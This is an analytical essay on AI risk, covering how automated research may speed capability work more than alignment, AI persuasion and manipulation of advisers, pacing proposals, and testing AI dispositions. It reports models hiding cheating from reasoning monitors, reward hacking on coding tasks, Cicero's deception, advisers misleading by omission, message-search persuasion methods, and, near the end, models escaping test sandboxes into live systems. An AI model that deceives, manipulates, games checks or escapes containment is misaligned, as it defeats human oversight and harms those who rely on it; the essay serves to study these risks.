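In AI research, useful and dangerous work overlap in their products as well as their skills. The research can produce a stronger AI, which would probably also be better at writing exploits, answering virology questions and persuading people, whereas a software patch is not a weapon. Faster AI research therefore increases the danger in the other three tasks, which makes this the strongest case of overlap among the four.

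### What the two kinds of research share

| Skill | In alignment research | In capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Build a test of whether a model deceives its users | Build a test of whether it can repair a program |
| Designing experiments | Find out which change in training makes a model cheat | Find out which change makes it learn faster |
| Interpreting results | Decide whether a model became honest or learned to look honest | Decide whether it learned mathematics or memorized the test |

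Methods can also move between safety research and capabilities research. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and try to get the strong one to outperform its teacher. Alignment researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AIs that know more than they do. But if a method works well, a company could also use it to make models more capable by training them on work that no human can grade.

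Companies that want AI to do difficult work need ways to check that work, so they will pay to develop them. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because alignment researchers can use the same methods. The drawback is that a developer can't count on an alignment method to speed up only alignment.

Each side also needs some skills of its own. Capability researchers, for example, need to make training code run faster on AI chips, which has little to do with whether a model is honest. Alignment researchers have to answer conceptual questions. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) lists some of them: what it means for a system to be aligned, how to define its willingness to accept correction, and what it should do when the people it serves disagree. Alignment researchers may also need AIs to think about deception and computer security, the dangerous fields that worry Yudkowsky.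 It is very hard to tell whether someone has the right definition of alignment, while a speedup in training code is easy to measure.

A developer can still choose which projects get its AIs and computing power. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, although that could change if researchers had to compare many ways of pre-training a model.

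### Three kinds of research

Developers can automate a job more easily if they can tell good work from bad, because they can train on that judgment and see what still needs fixing. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people check it.

In "number go up" research, success means a better score, such as higher accuracy at predicting internet text. Much capability research is like this, and so is some alignment research. For example, a developer can measure how often a model cheats on programming tasks and try to lower the rate.

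Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in a category he calls normal science. No single score shows whether work of this kind is good, so researchers ask whether an experiment was run well, what else could explain the result, and what to test next. New data or a mathematical proof often resolves their disagreements. Carlsmith's examples include two studies from 2025. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid its cheating without removing it. Other researchers can repeat and vary such experiments. They can also look inside the model and work at computer speed, which biologists can't do with a mouse.

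Conceptual research is work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are mostly of this kind. In alignment, it includes working out how a future AI might go wrong and deciding whether test results justify trusting a model. The category depends on how people check an idea rather than how hard it is to come up with. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and test his predictions.

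### Why capability research may speed up more

Lermen predicts an "asymmetric speedup", in which automation helps capability research much more than alignment research. Capability researchers have many tests with clear answers, and developers can train models on similar tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the best public model scored around 20% when the test came out in 2024, and several models had passed 85% by early 2026. Honesty and a lack of interest in power are much harder to define and score.

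Lermen also claims, too strongly, that models can't fake high performance on capability tests. Carlsmith points out that models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that capability research depends on, so poor checking will slow that research too. But mistakes in capability research are usually less serious. A team can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if there is a mistake in its argument that a very powerful model is safe.

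Alignment research could fall behind capability research even if AI sped up both. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI works 100 times as fast as people and can do 90% of capability research but only 60% of alignment research. By the formula used earlier for specialized models, capability research would go about nine times as fast as before and alignment research about two and a half times as fast. Alignment researchers would then have much less time to study each new level of capability. Running more AI agents on alignment would hardly help, because the work left to humans would limit the pace.

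### Whether people can recognize good alignment research

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that can do both kinds of work would take much more of the research people already do, rather than major conceptual breakthroughs.

Researchers could check conceptual work by having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, or by splitting the checking into small tasks. To test such a method, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the AI's help. If they succeeded, the method would have worked on at least one subject that they couldn't judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether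 the method helped people find them.

Carlsmith accepts that these methods may not go very far. A large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't judge a new paper on string theory, even after listening to AIs debate it. He would therefore also collect evidence about the AI that did the work. An employer with good reason to trust a programmer needs to catch only honest mistakes, while one who suspects sabotage has to look for deliberately hidden bugs. Similarly, people who knew that an AI was really trying to help could use weaker checks on its research.

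Yudkowsky and Soares think the checking would fail. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the field can't tell good alignment plans from bad ones, even when humans write the plans, nobody is trying to fool anyone, and people have years to think. They add that hiring experts doesn't solve this, because an organization may not know which experts to believe. For instance, the man who wrote the official US advice on passwords apologized in 2017 for recommending awkward strings of symbols, but banks still required them in 2025.

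Carlsmith concedes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so they may also disagree about whether an AI has matched the best human experts. But the supplement's examples of bad plans are broad, such as making an AI that seeks the truth or one that submits to people. A claim that some training method halves the rate of cheating is much easier to check, because another team can try the method.

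The objection also counts against leaving alignment to ordinary human researchers, since they would have to recognize a solution too. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because they hope for humans with enhanced intelligence. It is a bigger problem for people who only want to give today's researchers more time. Carlsmith acknowledges, however, that researchers often have good evidence that their human colleagues are doing their best, but may not have such evidence about an AI.

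The objection is strongest at the end of Carlsmith's plan, when somebody will have to decide whether the combined results show that it is safe to build an AI much more capable than its testers. Carlsmith agrees that this is partly conceptual work. Experiments with planted mistakes can show how often a checking method fails when someone knows the right answer, but nobody would know the right answer to this question.

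### More research than people can read or use

Human overseers may also have too much to read. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second. Together they would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people working full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000. If the number of AI researchers grew as fast as the world's AI computing power, that share would fall to about one part in a million within four years.

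People don't have to read all the AIs' output, just as the head of a laboratory doesn't read every note the staff write. But reading a sample is a better way to find widespread mistakes than isolated sabotage. If people read a random ten-thousandth of the output, they have a 63% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs in 10,000 places, but only a 0.01% chance of seeing a single act of sabotage. Other AIs could pick out the suspicious parts, but as Lermen notes, that requires an AI overseer that people can trust, and building one is among the goals of alignment research.

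Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AIs are smart enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this view wrongly assumes that alignment research will speed up along with the danger as AI becomes more capable. According to the paper, the main barriers are structural, and progress depends on building institutional capacity. For example, a company might need enough qualified reviewers, computing power set aside for safety work, and someone with the authority to stop a release when the results are bad.

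A smarter model doesn't provide any of these by itself, so a company that waits for the critical period to start building them may waste much of it. Developers can start fixing this problem now, unlike the problem of recognizing a correct solution. Carlsmith also thinks the plan could easily fail because developers don't give it enough time, staff or computing power, and the only remedy he offers is to do the work and make the time.

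### What AI has done in research so far

AI agents have begun to do some alignment research. Lermen cites 2026 experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents at Anthropic proposed ideas for weak-to-strong supervision and kept improving them. This problem suits automation because it comes with a score. Researchers commonly calculate the share of the gap between the two models that a method closes:

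(result − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

Suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right and a strong model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the method has closed half the gap. An agent can try one idea after another and keep whatever closes more of the gap.

Experiments like these are evidence that AI can take part in the first stage of Carlsmith's plan, but much weaker evidence about research that has no score. A high score on one problem can also mislead, because an agent may have tuned its method to particular models and questions. The useful test is to try the method on larger models and unfamiliar tasks, including tasks for which the researchers didn't have the correct answers when they developed it.

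The evidence that AI is speeding up capability research is stronger. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their best guess was that AI accounted for most of this acceleration, perhaps 80%.

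The estimate is for well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear scores. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was 1.4 times rather than 1.9. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed a year later for the same reason, rather than because AI was helping with the research. METR had access to internal evidence that might settle this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

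### What the fall in pretraining loss means

A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen. The usual measure is pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log(*p*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p* is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. A better model gives those tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

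*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a trend to loss figures for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token now rises by about 17% a year instead of 2%.

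This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out everything a model learns after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The earlier trend was also unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pre-training hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models got much better.

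The recent drop may therefore be partly due to OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and a large amount of unused computing power within a few months. The test text was also small, and Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

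Two broader measures of capability don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR published on December 5, that this may be because models differ in how well they use several output tokens.

The evidence overall better supports a speedup of 1.4 to 2 times than one of seven times. The loss figures show that pre-training is improving again, but they don't show who or what made the discoveries. None of these studies measures how much alignment research has sped up, which matters just as much for whether safety can keep pace.

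### Why a modest speedup could grow

People worry about a doubling because AI research can feed on itself. Lermen gives a simple model in which *C* is an AI's ability to do AI research, and the ability improves at a rate proportional to itself:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

The solution is exponential growth, *C*(*t*) = *C*₀*e*^(*kt*), where *C*₀ is the starting ability and *k* is a constant. Lermen acknowledges that growth would be slower if each discovery were harder to make than the last, or if researchers had to wait for chips, data or long experiments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AIs build better AIs that build better ones still. He reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis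 of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the most important part of that finding.

### How the leading companies treat automated AI research

The leading companies treat automated AI research as a danger while also working toward it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed this threshold. After reading METR's study, Cotra went further and thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz). In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had given a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

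According to Lermen, OpenAI's Pachocki predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Pachocki also wants developers to compare their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers machine-learning research, but Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on AI labor. Under that plan, cheap AI monitors pass doubtful cases to more capable ones.

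A threshold based on how much research has sped up has a serious weakness, because a company can cross it before anyone has measured the speedup. METR published its review nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found this for skills relevant to AI research.

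Evidence that would help outsiders judge the danger can also help rivals catch up. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's figures because they would show competitors where the company stood. The public may therefore have to depend on evaluators who see the data but can't reveal all of it.

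### Proposals to slow the loop

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with proposals for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

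The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait has more effect when the time between models is shorter. If a company takes six months to go from one model to the next, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time, and a 90-day wait adds about half. If AI cut the cycle to one month, a 14-day wait would add nearly half, and a 90-day wait would make the cycle four times as long. The real effect would be smaller because the company could keep using its older models for research during the wait. The wait also doesn't limit how much stronger each new model can be.

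OpenAI's leaders propose to limit AI capabilities directly. Mowshowitz quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as hoping that the field can agree to common limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies set a series of limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

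Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pre-training. It would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the time before the next limit finding better ways to train. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is still worth tracking, but notes that companies' scores are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

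These are good reasons not to use loss alone. A limit could combine loss with tests of finished models and with a measure of how much AI contributes to the research. Lorica plans to watch that contribution closely in 2027, along with whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A voluntary rule also puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't follow it, which may be why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one it wants the law to require.

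Any such law would have to define what counts as helping to build the next model. If a company could use a new model for alignment research but not capability research during the wait, safety work would get a lead of two or three months, much as defenders do when they get early access to a model that finds software flaws. But the company could also have the model work on weak-to-strong supervision, call this safety research, and use the results in its next training run. A ban on all research would prevent this but also delay safety work. Lawmakers could instead allow only narrow projects, such as looking for hidden faults in existing models, and have the outside evaluators stationed at each company check what the new model was doing.

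## Strategic and political advice: whether good counsel can be separated from manipulation

A government that wanted other countries to join it in slowing AI research would need good advice about what they would accept. AI might give that advice, but a system that understands people well enough to predict their decisions may also know how to change those decisions.

### What an adviser does

Suppose a foreign minister wants a rival country to let inspectors into its data centers. The adviser's job has four parts:

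- **Forecasting events.** Will the rival's government survive the winter, and can it get enough chips?
- **Modeling people.** What does the rival's leader fear about inspections, and how would voters in each country react to a deal?
- **Choosing a course.** Should the minister offer mutual inspections now or wait until after an election?
- **Winning agreement.** What should the minister say to the rival's negotiators, and to the public at home?

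Some forecasts need no knowledge of how to influence anyone. An AI can predict a harvest without being able to persuade a farmer. Modeling people is different. To compare possible offers, the adviser has to estimate

P(the leader accepts | the offer)

for each one. A manipulator needs the same kind of estimate for messages, including false ones, and then sends the message with the best chance of getting the desired response. Turning the adviser into a manipulator takes only a search over messages, much as Urbina and colleagues needed only a small change to make a drug-design program look for poisons.

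In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how much each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made open-source chatbots about 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. A small model became at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

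The first person such an adviser could manipulate is the minister, who talks to it often, tells it what the government wants, and consults it because it knows more. It could mislead the minister without lying, by leaving out a forecast that would have changed the minister's mind. It might do this because it had aims of its own or because whoever controlled it wanted the minister misled. Many voters already depend on AI in a similar way. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that millions of Americans were asking chatbots about the election, and that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

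### Two early systems that won agreement

The best-known early AI to combine these skills was Meta's Cicero, which played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command European powers, negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 2022 Meta's researchers reported that Cicero had played 40 anonymous online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves, partly from what they had said, and chose a plan. A language model then wrote messages to suit the plan.

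Meta's researchers tried to make Cicero honest and described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024). In one game Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would help defend England there. Some of Cicero's broken promises may have been honest changes of plan, since its messages were supposed to match what it planned when it wrote them. That explanation doesn't fit the North Sea case well, because Cicero had already made its arrangement with Germany.

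Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games between people and Cicero. They reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that Cicero won through strategy and was poor at both persuasion and deception. So an AI in 2022 could be good at choosing a course of action without being good at persuading people to take it.

The "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, helped people to agree without giving them a position to adopt. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose a statement using those predicted rankings, the members criticized it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

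That is a modest lead over the human mediators, but one person can't easily mediate for thousands of groups at once. The method depends on predicting what each person will endorse, and a dishonest sponsor could use the same predictions to pick, from the statements the group would accept, the one closest to the sponsor's own view.

AI can also improve a political discussion without changing anyone's position. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their opinions on policy did not change.

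### What makes AI persuasive

The largest study on this question is by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

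The researchers tried eight instructions, and the most effective was to offer a lot of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. But when told to use facts, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training the open-source models for persuasion, by choosing replies for their predicted effect, made them more persuasive but also about two points less accurate.

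Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on the study, as saying, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Telling the model about a participant's opinions and background added little to its persuasive effect, never more than a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 people. GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without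 it, although part of that difference may be due to the persuader being an AI rather than to the personal information.

These results weaken the argument that understanding people is what makes an adviser dangerous. So far, AI seems to persuade mainly through its knowledge of the subject. But the models in these experiments had only a few facts about each person, whereas a minister's adviser might draw on a year of private conversations.

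AI can also change how people feel about candidates. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The *Nature* study also found effects in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the chatbots made less accurate claims when they argued for right-wing positions.

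### Newer models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The humans could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance.

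| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

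In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. These are small sums, so the result may not carry over to larger decisions.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

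Facts may not fully explain why AI models are persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Instructing the models to use facts made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Opinions changed more in conversations where the AI urged people to take some action, but not in those full of sources and numbers. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the AI may have urged action because people were already being persuaded.

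### Whether honesty would be enough

Requiring an AI to tell the truth would separate good advice from the worst manipulation if the AI could become more persuasive only by becoming less accurate. But if true and relevant information is what persuades people, a truthful AI would keep most of its power to persuade them.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. By this definition, an adviser can be very persuasive without manipulating anyone. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that most persuasion is already honest, because the easiest way to get people to do something is to show them that it is in their interests. A very capable AI could find actions that benefit both the listener and itself, then present true evidence for them.

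Research on conspiracy theories gives some support to both sides. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted for at least two months, as Linch (2026) recounts in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. The same ability that produced this benefit would let an AI talk people into false beliefs.

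*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6.

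An instruction to be truthful removed more than half of the harmful effect and little or none of the helpful effect. Part of the reduction came from the model arguing against the theory, or otherwise failing to support it, in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for it. GPT-5.2, a later model, usually refused to promote the theory even without such an instruction, and people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

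The remaining 4.6 points are the harder problem. The AI could still mislead people by choosing suspicious-looking facts and leaving out the context, as Barnett and Gillen warned. These cases were also easy because nearly all the theories were false and a model could tell that from the request, whereas a minister's question about how to get a rival to accept inspections contains no such clue.

Good advice has to be accurate, but accuracy isn't enough, because an adviser can manipulate a client with true statements by leaving out whatever might change the client's mind. A fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time will miss the omission. A good adviser includes the strongest evidence against its own recommendation.

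### Why an adviser has more influence than a campaign

Outside experiments, AI persuasion has been much less impressive. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no visible effect on the 2026 midterms. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising but did worse than the polls had predicted. The Republican result is weak evidence, since many other things affect an election and advertisements don't test persuasion through conversation. Linch also gives real-world results more weight than experiments, and guesses that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general.

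*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a more natural setting with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot for eight weeks that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments moved opinion by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have the open conversation.

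That is reassuring about elections but much less so about advisers. A minister who asks an AI which policy to choose has requested the open conversation, and will probably listen carefully and ask follow-up questions. It also helps less that the effect fades, because a minister may sign an agreement the same afternoon, while a voter who changes their mind in June may have changed it back by November.

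Clients can't rely on noticing when something is wrong. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether listeners thought it had made things up. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, though frequent users were harder to persuade. A government would presumably hire an AI adviser because it trusted the adviser, and that trust may make it easier to persuade.

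### Ways to keep the counsel and limit the manipulation

**Analysis without drafting.** The AI could forecast events and compare options while people wrote the speeches and did the negotiating. This should protect the rival and the public fairly well, since AI's lead over expert persuaders disappeared when it was limited to human speed and length. The protection would fail if the minister's staff could submit hundreds of draft messages and ask how the rival would react to each, because that would recreate the search that Hackenburg and colleagues automated. A specialized forecasting model would have the same weakness. This approach also wouldn't protect the minister, who would still depend on the AI's analysis.

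**Advisers that show their evidence.** Requiring a source for every claim would help staff catch false ones. But checking 37 claims from one conversation, at five minutes each, would take about three hours. It would be better to limit the adviser to the few claims its recommendation depends on, and to require the best evidence against the recommendation too. Developers and governments can write these rules into an adviser's instructions. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a tool for voters that relies on written constraints of this kind. But instructions are a weak safeguard against a model whose own goals favor misleading its users.

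General suspicion of an adviser is a poor substitute for checking the advice, because it can make people resist good advice as well as bad. In the conversations studied in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists, and people who thought the model was biased were harder to persuade.

**Rival advisers.** Each side in a negotiation could have its own AI, as each side in a lawsuit has its own lawyer. The minister could also have a second AI used only to argue against the first one's advice. There is some evidence that this could work. After GPT-4o had talked people into a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues had it correct its false claims in a second conversation, and people's belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But the researchers also told people that the first AI had misled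 them, whereas a minister hearing two confident advisers disagree would not be told which was wrong.

Rival advisers protect people least when one is much more capable than the other, or when both have the same fault. For example, two copies of one model might leave out the same fact. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI companies could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. Advisers from different developers would reduce this risk, and a human expert with independent information would reduce it further.

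All three measures work best on questions that people can check afterward. Officials can track how accurate an adviser's forecasts are and learn how far to trust them. They can't score advice on a one-time decision this way, such as whether to accept a treaty, because they never see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk to track, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced the list to three and left persuasion out. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would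 instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Mowshowitz objected strongly to the removal of persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered its inclusion one of the first version's strengths, and pointed out that it was no longer even on the list of risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than as a core risk. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That matters for persuasion because two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how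 much they persuaded people.

Other frameworks, including Google's, still cover the subject. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI ran on nine controversial topics. In these tests, more capable models were generally more persuasive.

The evidence since 2025 partly supports OpenAI's decision. Most of the persuasive effects fade, corrections can reverse them, and hidden persuasion over eight weeks did very little. But this evidence is about changing ordinary people's opinions. A single official who acts on bad advice could do severe and irreversible harm, and limits on campaigning and lobbying don't apply to an AI that an official has asked for help. To measure that risk, a company could give experienced officials AI advisers during several weeks of simulated crises, secretly instruct some of the advisers to favor one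 outcome, and see how often the officials choose it and whether anyone notices the bias.

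## Whether an AI's dispositions can be known well enough

A government that used an AI adviser would want to know whether the adviser tended to mislead people. A company that let an AI defend its network would want to know whether the AI would stay within its orders. Neither could rely on its AI having good dispositions unless someone could check beforehand.

An ordinary test isn't enough to show that a model will behave well in real work, where the consequences are real, the model may believe that nobody is checking, and the quickest way to finish the task may be one its users would forbid. Developers would have to show that the model behaves well when all three conditions hold at once. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can't safely create such situations on purpose, but in 2026 several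 of them created milder versions by accident.

### Four break-ins during security tests

AI companies test their models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

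In all four incidents, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

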